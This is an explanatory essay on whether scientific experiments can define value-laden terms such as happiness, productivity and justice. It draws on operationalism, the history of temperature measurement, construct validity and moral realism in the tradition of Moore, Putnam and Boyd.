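# Can a scientific experiment define productivity, happiness or justice?

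## What would it mean for an experiment to define a word like happiness?

People use the words productivity, happiness and justice in everyday argument, and researchers try to measure all three. Economists publish productivity figures, psychologists score happiness from questionnaires, and governments run trials to learn whether a policy makes people better off or treats them more fairly. Happiness and justice are value terms, words that normally imply that something is good, bad, right or wrong. Productivity is usually one too, since most managers would see a rise in a factory's productivity as good news.

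An experiment can show how a change affects a recorded number. Whether it can also show that the number should be called "happiness" is a separate question, one that involves ethics, the philosophy of measurement, and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

### How an experiment gets its outcome

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, change something for one group but not another, and then compare the groups on a measure called the outcome variable. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference larger than chance would readily produce is good evidence that the change caused it. Researchers choose the outcome variable beforehand, because if they chose it after seeing the results, they could pick whichever measure made the treatment look best.

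Medical researchers have worked out in some detail what this choice involves. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines the primary outcome as the one most important to people with a stake in the trial, such as patients, clinicians, policy makers and funders. So researchers have to judge what matters before they collect any data. They then have to specify the outcome completely. One of the guideline's examples starts with the general heading of depression, then specifies a measuring instrument (the total score on the MADRS, a rating scale for depressive symptoms), a way of using each patient's score (its change since the start), a way of summing up each group (the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half) and a date (eight weeks after randomisation). This replaces "Does the treatment relieve depression?" with a question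 a statistician can answer, "Had a larger share of the treated patients at least halved their score eight weeks after randomisation?"

Depression in this example is a construct, something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The rating scale is the measure, which turns a patient's condition into a score. The written procedure for detecting or scoring the construct is an operational definition. Another team could study the same construct with a different questionnaire, which would give them a different operational definition of depression.

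There is often a middle stage between the everyday word and the score. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) follows the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier in separating three things: the background concept, or the ambiguous ordinary word; the systematised concept, or one definite meaning chosen from its possible meanings; and the indicator, or the scoring procedure that supplies evidence about particular cases. Its example is residential segregation. In 1928 Thomas Woofter, an early student of the subject, felt he had to draw two maps of each city. One marked the areas where Black residents were the majority and the other had a dot for every 100 Black residents, and the word "segregation" covered both patterns. Sixty years later the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton compared 20 numerical indices of segregation and used a statistical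 analysis to sort them into five clusters. They interpreted these as five forms of segregation: uneven spread across neighbourhoods, lack of contact with the majority, confinement to a small area, closeness to the city centre, and the joining of minority neighbourhoods into one large enclave.

They preferred to measure unevenness with the dissimilarity index, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of minority residents who would have to move for every neighbourhood to match the make-up of the whole city. A sociologist could use a different index and still be studying unevenness. This is why Risjord and colleagues insist that the index is evidence that a definition is satisfied, not the definition itself.

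### Three senses of "define"

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a chemist discovers the definition of gold, a lexicographer discovers the definition of "cool", and a mathematician lays down the definition of "group". These are different tasks, and someone who hopes an experiment will define happiness might have any of them in mind.

The easiest way for an experimenter to define a word is to do what a mathematician does and declare what it will mean. A psychologist writes in the study plan that "happiness" will mean a participant's average answer to five questions, and within that study it does. Philosophers call this a stipulative definition. It doesn't have to match earlier uses of the word, so no result can refute it, and no result can support it because it was complete before the first participant arrived. In every experiment with a stated outcome, the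 researchers, rather than the experiment itself, define the terms in this sense.

Researchers rarely invent a definition from nothing, though. Usually they want a meaning that keeps the central uses of the old word and tidies up the rest, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication. Data can help researchers judge how well an explication serves its purpose. In the segregation research, Massey and Denton found that the 20 indices fell into five clusters, but they had to decide whether all five counted as segregation. They decided that all five did, for reasons that were partly moral. In arguing that closeness to the centre mattered, for example, they pointed out that the centre held the oldest and most substandard housing. They later coined "hypersegregation" for a group that scores at least 0.6 on four of the five dimensions, arguing that the separate harms compound one another.

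Physicists have sometimes gone further and dropped a word's old meaning altogether. Nobody now objects that Newton's "mass" differs from what people previously meant by the word, because the new concept proved useful to physicists. The philosophers Alexandrova and Fabian observe in *Democratising Measurement* that well-being researchers hardly ever say openly that it doesn't matter whether life satisfaction really is well-being. Many do, however, justify a definition by saying that it suits their instruments or fits a new dataset, without defending the value judgments it contains.

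A lexicographer reports how people use a word, and experiments can help. The experimenter describes cases to competent speakers, varies one feature at a time, and records when they apply the word. *True happiness* (Phillips et al., 2017) reports five studies of this kind. Scientists had settled on a purely psychological definition of happiness (plenty of pleasant feeling, little unpleasant feeling, high life satisfaction), and the studies tested whether ordinary judgements also depend on how morally good the person's life is. In the first study, judgements did depend on this, among both academic researchers and untrained participants. Later experimenters have disputed what the pattern reveals about the concept, but both sides agree on what kind of evidence would count. A descriptive definition has to fit usage, so a clear case that speakers classify differently is an objection to it.

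Such a study can establish only facts about speakers, such as whether most of them would call a contented villain happy. If most refuse, someone who thinks the villain is happy, and that disapproval is distorting most people's judgement, can accept every number in the study and still disagree with the majority.

The chemist's job is different again, because it requires investigating the metal and not the word. In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished the idea that people attach to the word "gold" (a yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible body) from the inner constitution on which those visible qualities depend. An account of the inner constitution is a real definition. For an experiment to define happiness in this way, speakers would need to agree on enough clear examples for researchers to examine. The examples would need to share some underlying nature that explains why they look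 alike. That nature would also have to settle doubtful cases, as a chemical test settles whether a yellow stone that looks like gold is gold. People who ask "What is happiness?" may not want this kind of definition. The same encyclopedia entry raises the difficulty for Socrates's question "What is virtue?", which can be read as a request for a clearer view of how we use the word or as an inquiry into an ideal that is partly independent of our use.

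### Words that describe and evaluate

Gold is an easy case partly because calling something gold does not praise it. Many words in social research express praise or blame through a description. Philosophers call the concepts behind them thick, a label that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Thick terms such as "cruel", "selfish" and "generous" both describe and evaluate, while thin terms such as "good", "bad", "right" and "ought" evaluate without describing much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent also put herself ahead of others to some significant degree.

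The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a definition of thick concepts in 2002 that philosophers of science still use. A concept is thick, on Anderson's account, if it meets three conditions:

- empirical facts guide people in applying it;
- applying it licenses conclusions about what is good or what someone ought to do;
- interests and values guide its extension, that is, they determine which things belong together under the concept.

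Alexandrova and Fabian check well-being against each condition. Parents look at how a child behaves to see whether the child is well, and statisticians compile indices, so facts guide how people apply the term. The resulting assessments inform decisions about what to do for the child or the population, which is usually their purpose. Defining well-being also requires a judgement about what is good for the people in question. This is why researchers have long disagreed about whether well-being is a state of mind and, if it is, which one.

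The third condition is the problem for an experimenter. If what counts as "well-being" depends partly on values, someone with different values may count different things without having overlooked any fact.

Some of these words are hard to classify as thick. Samuel Scheffler noted that "just", "fair" and "well-being" have less descriptive content than "cruel" but more than "good", and suggested that thickness comes in degrees. Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only part of how people ordinarily use it. On either view, a person who calls a pay scale unfair is normally objecting to it.

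Many of these concepts are also contested, meaning that competent users disagree, with reasons, about what the concepts properly apply to. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that for some of them this disagreement is endless but genuine.

### An example: the shorter week

Suppose a firm employs office staff and warehouse staff, all on a 40-hour week. It randomly chooses half of its office teams and moves them to 32 hours for six months, while the other office teams stay at 40. The warehouse staff take no part. The trial is large and well run, the quality of the work does not change, and everyone accepts the results.

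| | 40-hour week | 32-hour week | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output per hour | 10 units | 11 units | up 10% |
| Output per worker per week | 400 units | 352 units | down 12% |
| Reported mood | | | better |
| Reported life satisfaction | | | unchanged |

When the trial ends, the firm extends the shorter week to the whole office and leaves the warehouse on 40 hours.

The shorter week has made the office staff more productive per hour but less productive per worker per week. Hourly output rose to 11 units, but it would have had to reach 12.5 to keep each worker's weekly total at 400. A manager with a fixed volume of orders will look at the weekly figure, because the firm now needs nearly 114 people to do what 100 did before. An employee who sees working time as what they give up, and a free day as a gain, will look at the hourly figure. Both calculations are correct, and each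 person can give a reason for their choice.

Whether the staff are happier also depends on what happiness means. If it is emotional well-being, the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, then the better moods suggest that it rose. If it is life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, then it did not change. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's finding that different aspects of people's subjective experience relate differently to income. How much money matters to happiness therefore depends on which aspect one calls happiness. This is her answer to a researcher who might say that the choice of measure matters little because the various measures generally rise and fall together. The firm also did not use a third family of questionnaires, which ask about purpose, autonomy and connection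 with other people, and which might have shown a rise, a fall or no change.

The firm has even less to go on with fairness, since none of its outcome variables is called that. It could easily construct one from the gap in weekly hours between office and warehouse, which went from zero to eight, and nobody disputes that figure either. A warehouse worker may call the gap unfair because the firm gave a benefit to some employees and withheld it from others through no fault of their own. A director may reply that the jobs differ, that a warehouse has to stay open, and that no warehouse worker is worse off than before. The firm could survey the whole workforce and find that, say, 70 percent consider the arrangement unfair. That would show what employees think, but the director could still disagree with them.

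All the parties accept a set of results but still have three disagreements. Perhaps these remain only because nobody has yet fixed what the words mean. Some philosophers and scientists have thought that measurement could do this, most directly the operationalists, who held that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Others have hoped that research might uncover what happiness or justice really is.

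The firm also experimented on its staff. It used a lottery to decide who would have a free day for six months, and it left out the warehouse. Suppose an employee asks whether it was right to run the trial, and the firm proposes to find out by running another one. The second trial would also need an outcome variable, presumably some measure of harm, consent or fair treatment. Can an experiment judge the ethics of experiments if somebody must first decide how to measure ethics?

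## Can a word mean nothing more than the way it is measured?

The office staff in the shorter-week trial reported better moods but unchanged life satisfaction, and their firm could not agree on whether they were happier. The American physicist Percy Bridgman had a theory of meaning that would end the argument. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote, "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," and by operations he meant chiefly the things people do to measure something. On this view, called operationalism, the mood questionnaire and the life-satisfaction questionnaire define two different concepts, so once the firm knows that one score rose and the other did not, there is no further fact about happiness to dispute.

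### Why a physicist wanted such a theory

Bridgman studied matter under high pressure at Harvard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang traces the theory partly to the difficulty of measuring pressure in this work. Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. Each time he beat his own record, he needed a new way to measure pressure, and until he had one, it was unclear what a figure for the pressure would mean.

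Einstein's theory of relativity gave Bridgman a further reason. Newton had assumed that time flows evenly everywhere, so that two events either happen together or do not, for every observer. Einstein asked how an observer would find out. If the events are far apart, the observer can check whether light beams sent from each reach the midpoint together. Two observers moving relative to each other can both do this correctly and get different answers, so "simultaneous" has to mean simultaneous for a given observer. Bridgman thought physicists could have left room for this discovery years earlier if they had asked what they were doing when they judged two events simultaneous. He considered Newton's absolute time meaningless rather than false, because nobody could describe a way of measuring it.

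He made the same point about length. To measure a house, a surveyor lays a rod along the wall, marks where it ends, moves it along and counts the repetitions. To measure a large estate, she tapes one base line and works out the other distances from the angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry applies to it. Astronomers infer the distances of the nearer stars from small shifts in their apparent position, and those of remoter stars from how bright a star of that type should be. Physicists find the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman concluded that the distance to a remote star is an entirely different kind of thing from the distance to a goalpost 100 metres away.

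Two procedures can even give different numbers for the same object. Bridgman imagined measuring the length of a moving streetcar. A physicist could climb aboard with a metre stick and measure the car as if it were standing still. Einstein's procedure uses observers with synchronised clocks all along the track. The two who are level with the ends of the car at an agreed moment measure the distance between their positions. Both procedures give the same length for a car at rest. When the car moves, the length measured on board stays the same, but Einstein's procedure gives a shorter one.

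From such cases Bridgman concluded that two sets of operations give two concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. For convenience, he allowed physicists to keep the single word "length" as long as their procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever they can carry out both. But he warned that more accurate instruments might some day reveal a difference, and that people who had forgotten about the two procedures would then be unprepared, as physicists had been before Einstein.

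The concession doesn't help the firm, because mood and life satisfaction gave different results in its own trial. Even Bridgman's relaxed rule therefore gives it no reason to use one name for both. Bridgman expected this sort of result outside physics. He believed that many questions about "social and philosophical subjects" would prove meaningless when examined in operational terms, and he suggested that anyone who examined a popular discussion of morals this way would see how much reform was needed.

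### Objections and replies

Suppose a psychologist finds that people give higher happiness scores when an interviewer is watching. She would normally conclude that her questionnaire partly measures politeness and try to improve it. A strict operationalist cannot describe her work this way, because if the questionnaire defines happiness, it measures happiness perfectly whatever it contains, and a revised questionnaire introduces a new concept instead of measuring the old one better. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection in 1972, arguing that a method that defines a concept is automatically valid, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is valid.

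If a word meant only the way it is measured, concepts would also multiply. L. J. Russell raised an early version of this objection in a 1928 review of Bridgman's book, and the psychologist Christopher Green considers it decisive. Russell accepted for the sake of argument that rulers and triangulation yield two concepts of length. As Green explains in *Operationism again*, the same reasoning yields two concepts when there are two different rulers, when two people use one ruler, or when one person uses it on two occasions. The philosopher Carl Hempel, once sympathetic to operationism, later complained that concepts would multiply endlessly and defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe.

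Bridgman answered that his critics assumed length was one thing before asking how operations could define it. A ruler and a light beam may measure the same aspect of reality, but he thought scientists had to show that they do, and that their results should at least agree. Green replies that agreement means nothing unless there is something for the measurements to agree about. A thermometer in a man's mouth and a tape measure around his belly might both read 37, even though they measure different things.

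The third difficulty was that physicists use many concepts that no instrument reads directly, such as the stress inside a solid beam or the wavefunction of quantum mechanics. When Bridgman accused Einstein of deserting the operational standpoint in the general theory of relativity, Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need a separate test for each of its assertions. Bridgman came to accept concepts of this kind provided the theory was connected to measurement somewhere, and he counted calculations on paper as operations too. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that operationalism rules out almost nothing if operations include thinking and writing, but rules out much of physics if they include only laboratory procedures.

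Bridgman later qualified his statement equating concepts with operations. In 1938 he wrote that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he told a symposium on operationalism that he had created a Frankenstein. Chang points out that even a universally accepted standard metre falls far short of covering everything people mean by length.

Chang nonetheless thinks much of Bridgman's practice is worth keeping without his theory of meaning. Bridgman worried most when people applied a familiar concept in a new domain without noticing that their usual procedure no longer worked there. Someone who compares the happiness of infants with that of adults faces this problem, since infants can't fill in a questionnaire. Chang also thinks operational definitions can give theories more content. The more quantities scientists can measure independently of one another, the more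 of a theory's predicted relations they can test.

### What psychologists made of it

Psychologists took up operationalism more eagerly than physicists did. Behaviourists were trying to displace colleagues who relied on introspection, and they valued measurement operations because anyone could watch them. In 1935, Stanley Smith Stevens, at Harvard, promised a procedure for defining concepts that would end scientific revolutions. He held that, for scientific purposes, to have an experience is to react differently to different things, since reactions are what an observer can record.

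Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, was less radical. He measured an animal's hunger by the time since its last feeding because he needed some way to control hunger in his experiments, but he did not deny that it was a feeling. Green argues that Tolman reversed the purpose of Bridgman's doctrine by using operations to make talk of unobservable things respectable, when Bridgman had used them to get rid of such things. The hours without food were a sign of hunger, just as high blood pressure may be a sign of anger.

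Bridgman was dismayed by his new followers. He regarded his own operations as private, something only he could check, and he privately declared that he had washed his hands of Stevens. He also had a long dispute with B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the next generation, who was critical of the psychologists' version too. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, Skinner objects that operationists had made definition their key term without rigorously defining it. They could not take literally Bridgman's claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations, but they had found nothing equally explicit to replace it, so they kept returning to the same few roundabout phrases. For instance, a psychologist who writes that she understands hunger "in terms of" hours without food has not said whether hunger is those hours or whether the hours are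 evidence of it.

### Temperature

If measurement has ever fixed the meaning of an everyday word, it did so with temperature. People started with objects that felt hot or cold and ended with a scale that everyone accepts. The history is awkward for operationalists, however, because at the start nobody could say which thermometer was right. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of that name, lays out the circle that early experimenters faced:

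1. An experimenter cannot observe temperature directly, so she observes something else, such as the volume of some mercury in a glass tube.
2. To get from volume to temperature she needs a law connecting them, for example that mercury expands equally for each equal rise in temperature.
3. To test this law she has to plot the mercury's volume against the true temperature.
4. To know the true temperature she needs a thermometer that she already trusts.

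She could try to derive the law from a theory of heat, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to test their theories of heat.

This problem was practical as well as logical. Instrument makers could mark thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water so that all three read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, but the readings differed in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. A strict operationalist could accept three kinds of temperature, but most physicists believed there was only one and wanted to know which liquid measured it accurately.

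In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, mixed hot and cold water to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should mix to 50 degrees, and that he could calculate the result for other proportions in the same way. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each successive degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this, and testing it would have required a thermometer already known to be reliable.

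Chang describes the way out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. People first trusted thermoscopes, tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. Once people relied on thermoscopes, they found cases where the device and the skin disagreed. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Experimenters decided to believe the thermoscope, although they had first trusted it because it agreed with sensation.

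The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault carried out a later round of correction in the 1840s. He gave up trying to prove that any thermometer was correct and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. The test assumes only that a body cannot have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers did badly. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and another made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers did much better. Granados Mateo notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that those filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another. Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to make a small adjustment, but mercury was reliable enough at the lower temperatures involved. His results showed that air thermometers were more consistent than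 their rivals, but not that they were correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went on to define temperature through the theory of heat engines, and physicists then had to connect his abstract scale with real gas thermometers.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Another part of NYU's *Inventing Temperature* quotes his definition, in which successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, serve certain aims of inquiry better. A new stage may only refine the old one, as when people added numbers to the thermoscope, or it may correct what it started from, much as Chang can use his glasses to find the scratches on them. Success isn't guaranteed, and Chang cites alchemists' attempts to make gold as a dead end. He also admits that a scientist, unlike a mathematician refining an estimate, has no fixed rule for getting to the next stage.

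An operationalist has trouble calling any of this a correction. If "temperature" had first meant how warm things feel, the thermoscope would only have introduced a second concept, and could not have shown that feelings of warmth are an unreliable guide to the first. Something besides the current measuring procedure must have kept the meaning the same while the procedures changed.

Chang finds meaning beyond measurement in ordinary practical knowledge. His best example is a faulty thermometer made by the English potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that pieces of clay shrank in such heat, assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature, and started his scale at the point where objects glow red. When he converted his scale into Fahrenheit, his air-furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist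 John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows brightly, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat. Daniell could see the error without a better thermometer because he relied on what everyone knew about fires, fuel and melting metal, which linked the heat of a kiln to the heat of a kitchen.

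Such links also distinguish real agreement between instruments from a mere match in numbers, as with the man whose mouth and belly both measure 37. But they didn't make any single instrument reliable. Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, judged that the standards of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

### Construct validity

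Psychologists eventually replaced operationalism with a method that resembles this history. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what researchers should find out about a test before publishing it. One of its answers was construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test's scores as measurements of the attribute in question. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The paper considers how to measure an attribute, such as anxiety or hunger, when a researcher has no procedure that she is willing to treat as its definition. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need in the body's tissues will not equate it with hours since feeding, because an animal that has been running needs food sooner than one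 that has been asleep.

Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score is no guide to the other.) If the researcher wants only to predict sweating, she needs only this figure. If she claims that the test measures a tendency to be anxious, she needs more evidence, because a colleague can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students also dread failing. Cronbach and Meehl supposed that the test also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to members of their fraternity, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and hardly at all with their career aims. One would expect this pattern from a theory of anxiety, but not from the ambition hypothesis.

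Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of expected relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so no single procedure defines it and researchers can replace any procedure they use to measure it. Their examples included temperature and Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers thought a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for what had misled the teachers.

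Scores on two questionnaires may agree simply because some people tend to tick high numbers whatever the question. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore recommended a routine check, which is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. The following table uses invented correlations for anxiety and ambition, each measured by a questionnaire and by friends' ratings.

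| | Anxiety (questionnaire) | Ambition (questionnaire) | Anxiety (friends) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition (questionnaire) | 0.35 | | |
| Anxiety (friends) | 0.55 | 0.12 | |
| Ambition (friends) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Questionnaire scores and friends' ratings agree fairly well on anxiety (a correlation of 0.55) and ambition (0.50), which is convergent evidence. Both correlations are higher than any between anxiety and ambition in the table. This is discriminant evidence that the measures of anxiety are not just measures of ambition. The method also has an effect, since anxiety and ambition correlate at 0.35 when both scores come from questionnaires but at only about 0.1 when the methods differ.

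Real data often looked much worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected something general, such as how well liked each child was, much more than courtesy in particular.

Some theorists think that no pattern of correlations is enough to make a test valid. According to Ramminger and Jacobs in *Primacy of theory*, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A metre stick is a valid measure of length even when all the rods it measures are equally long and its readings therefore cannot correlate with anything. Schimmack's complaint in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* is the more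 ordinary one that researchers cite construct validity but few test it in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Economists now have their own reason to return to the method, because a researcher can ask an AI model to draft many plausible definitions of a concept such as trust, each with slightly different boundaries. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, recommend using a network of expected relations to choose among them. They add that where the theory behind the network is weak, a measure may fail to fit only because the theory is wrong.

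### From a score to a reason for acting

Now suppose that a government adopts an operational definition of a value term in earnest. "Happiness" will mean a person's average answer to five questions, and nothing more. Its advisers argue as follows:

- This policy raises happiness.
- Happiness is worth promoting.
- So there is a reason to adopt this policy.

A good trial could establish the first statement, given the definition. Most people already accept the second, but they understand happiness in the ordinary sense. Under the new definition, the second statement means that raising people's average answers to five questions is worth doing, and nobody has yet given a reason to believe that. If the advisers use the new sense in the first statement and the ordinary sense in the second, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two statements are about different things.

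The difference between a word's meaning and its measure is easiest to see when someone raises the score by the wrong means. If a manager told staff that their bonuses depended on their answers to a happiness questionnaire, the average score would probably rise within a week. The staff would then be happier, if happiness meant nothing more than the score. Anyone who objects that only the answers have changed is relying on a meaning of "happy" that goes beyond the questionnaire.

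An operationalist could try to supply the missing reason by arguing that people normally answer honestly, that their answers reveal how they feel, and that how they feel matters. This could be a good argument, but it appeals to feelings and their importance, which the definition left out. Following Bridgman's rule strictly and speaking of "happiness-1" and "happiness-2" would not avoid the problem either. The firm could then describe its results without confusion, but it would still have to decide which of the two to pursue.

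Temperature lost a connection with how warm things feel. Someone who has just come in from the snow and someone who has just left a hot bath will disagree about whether a room is warm, and the thermometer doesn't show which of them is comfortable. But "temperature" never implied that more of it was better, so it had no comparable meaning to lose. Someone who wants a hotter room and someone who wants a cooler one can use the same thermometer. Scientists could therefore justify giving up sensation as the standard by pointing to better consistency and prediction, which people with opposite preferences had equal reason to welcome.

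When people act on a temperature, their reasons come from something other than the measurement itself. A doctor treats a patient whose temperature is 40°C because of what physicians have learned about fevers and because the patient wants to get well. If physicists redefined the degree, the doctor would need only a conversion table, but citizens can reasonably ask whether a ministry that redefines happiness is still promoting what they cared about.

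Chang counts a change in measurement as progress when it improves a generally recognised virtue of knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency or scope. A happiness scale could improve in all of these and still measure something that isn't worth having. Construct validity helps, since it lets a researcher treat a score as evidence of happiness instead of as happiness itself. But she has to say what happiness should be related to, and because happiness is a value term, people with different values will expect different relations. If a man is content because his family is deceiving him, someone who thinks well-being is a state of mind will expect a good measure to give him a high score, but someone who thinks well-being requires a true view of one's own life will take a high score as a sign that the measure has failed.

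Measurements can still correct people's beliefs about their own happiness in some respects. A woman may remember a miserable week and then find that her daily notes describe mostly pleasant days. She can reasonably accept that she misremembered, much as a shivering man may conclude from a thermometer that he has a fever and the room is not cold. But if she accepts that the days were pleasant and still says her life is going badly because she is wasting it, more notes of the same kind would not show that she is mistaken.

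Physicists eventually had a theory of heat as well as reliable thermometers. The kinetic theory, which attributes heat to the motion of particles too small to see, explained why mercury expands and what physicists had been measuring. The woman's claim would look different if a science of value could explain a good life in the same way.

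## Could science discover what goodness or justice is, as it discovered what water is?

People drank water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Chemists could then correct ordinary judgements, for example if a clear liquid in a stream bed turned out not to be water. Some philosophers think that goodness also has an underlying nature that research could reveal. If so, a scientist might one day be able to tell the woman who thinks she is wasting her life whether she is right. The best-known argument against this view is more than a century old.

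### Moore's open question

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore wanted to know whether anyone could define "good" in other terms. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, considered such candidates as "pleasant" and "what we desire to desire", and rejected them all by the same argument:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other description, for example "pleasant".
2. Then to ask of a pleasant thing whether it is good is only to ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Anyone who seriously asks this has failed to understand the words.
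3. But people who understand both words do ask whether some pleasant thing is good, and they are not confused.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same thing happens with every other description. "Good" therefore has no definition, and it names a simple property unlike any other.

Moore thought "what we desire to desire" was one of the more plausible definitions of "good". If it were correct, "Is it good to desire to desire this?" would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire this?", and Moore was sure that nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind. He told readers to try the "experiment" on one definition after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* adds that Henry Sidgwick had already used the argument in passing against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer.

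Those who reply with the example of chemistry accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. In the 1780s a chemist who knew what people meant by "water" could still doubt whether it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so the question was open even though the answer was yes. Reflecting on the word "water" could not have revealed the answer, because "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but stand for the same stuff. In the same way, "good" and some description of human life might differ in meaning and still stand for the same property. Moore's test compares what people have in mind when they use two expressions, so it cannot rule this out.

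It doesn't follow that goodness is any such property. Naturalists in this debate think that moral facts are part of the natural world that science studies. They still have to say which property goodness is and how anyone could find out.

### How a word can refer to something nobody understands

She also needs to explain how people could have been talking about that property all along. For water, many philosophers accept an explanation that Hilary Putnam made famous in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, identical to ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H2O. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Most people who hear the story judge that our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ, and that it did so before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. The reference depended on which liquid each population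 had been in contact with when it used the word. Philosophers call this a causal theory of reference.

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd extended the theory to morality. On his account, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For a chemical term, these processes include ways of recognising easy samples, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts. People can make large mistakes and still refer to the property. Boyd notes that Newton's followers were wrong about the structure of space and time but were still talking about mass and energy.

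According to Boyd, our use of "good" has been regulated by a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. The things that satisfy them form a cluster because satisfying one need in moderation tends to help satisfy the others, and because certain social arrangements hold the cluster together. Boyd suggests that these arrangements include mutual respect, democracy and access to education. On this view, goodness is the cluster plus whatever holds it together, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes them.

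Health has a similar structure. A strong heart, sound sleep and a working immune system tend to support one another, and medical research sometimes shows that a person who seems well is not. But sometimes one patient is better off than another in one respect and worse off in a different one, and no medical fact determines which of them is healthier. Boyd expects some moral questions to have no answer for the same reason, and he regards this as a fact about goodness rather than a failure of research.

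Evidence from psychology and history would bear on this theory. Psychologists could find out which needs people have and how badly they suffer when these go unmet. If meeting one need usually damaged the rest, there would be no cluster for "good" to refer to. Historians could check whether moral opinion has tended to follow discoveries about human needs. Boyd counts political history as a source of experiments, and thinks people could not have understood what democracy does for human life until the first limited democracies existed. He also considers the divine right of kings, an awkward case because talk of "rights" seems to have followed the interests of kings and aristocrats. He replies that the doctrine would have been useless as propaganda if people had not usually connected rights with real human needs.

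Boyd thinks moral knowledge is in one way easier to explain than chemical knowledge. The early guess that matter consists of particles was largely luck, but creatures that could not recognise their own needs would not have survived long.

But the evidence bears on only part of the theory. Someone who objects to factory farming could accept every finding about human needs and still object that Boyd leaves out animals. He could add animals to the cluster, but it is hard to think of a discovery about humans that would give him a reason to. He also says that people don't ordinarily treat a religious doctrine as a theory of moral goodness unless it addresses human well-being. If so, part of the link between goodness and human well-being comes from how we decide what counts as moral talk, and historians could not have discovered that part by studying moral talk. Boyd treats justice as derived from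 the good and does not try to work out an account of it.

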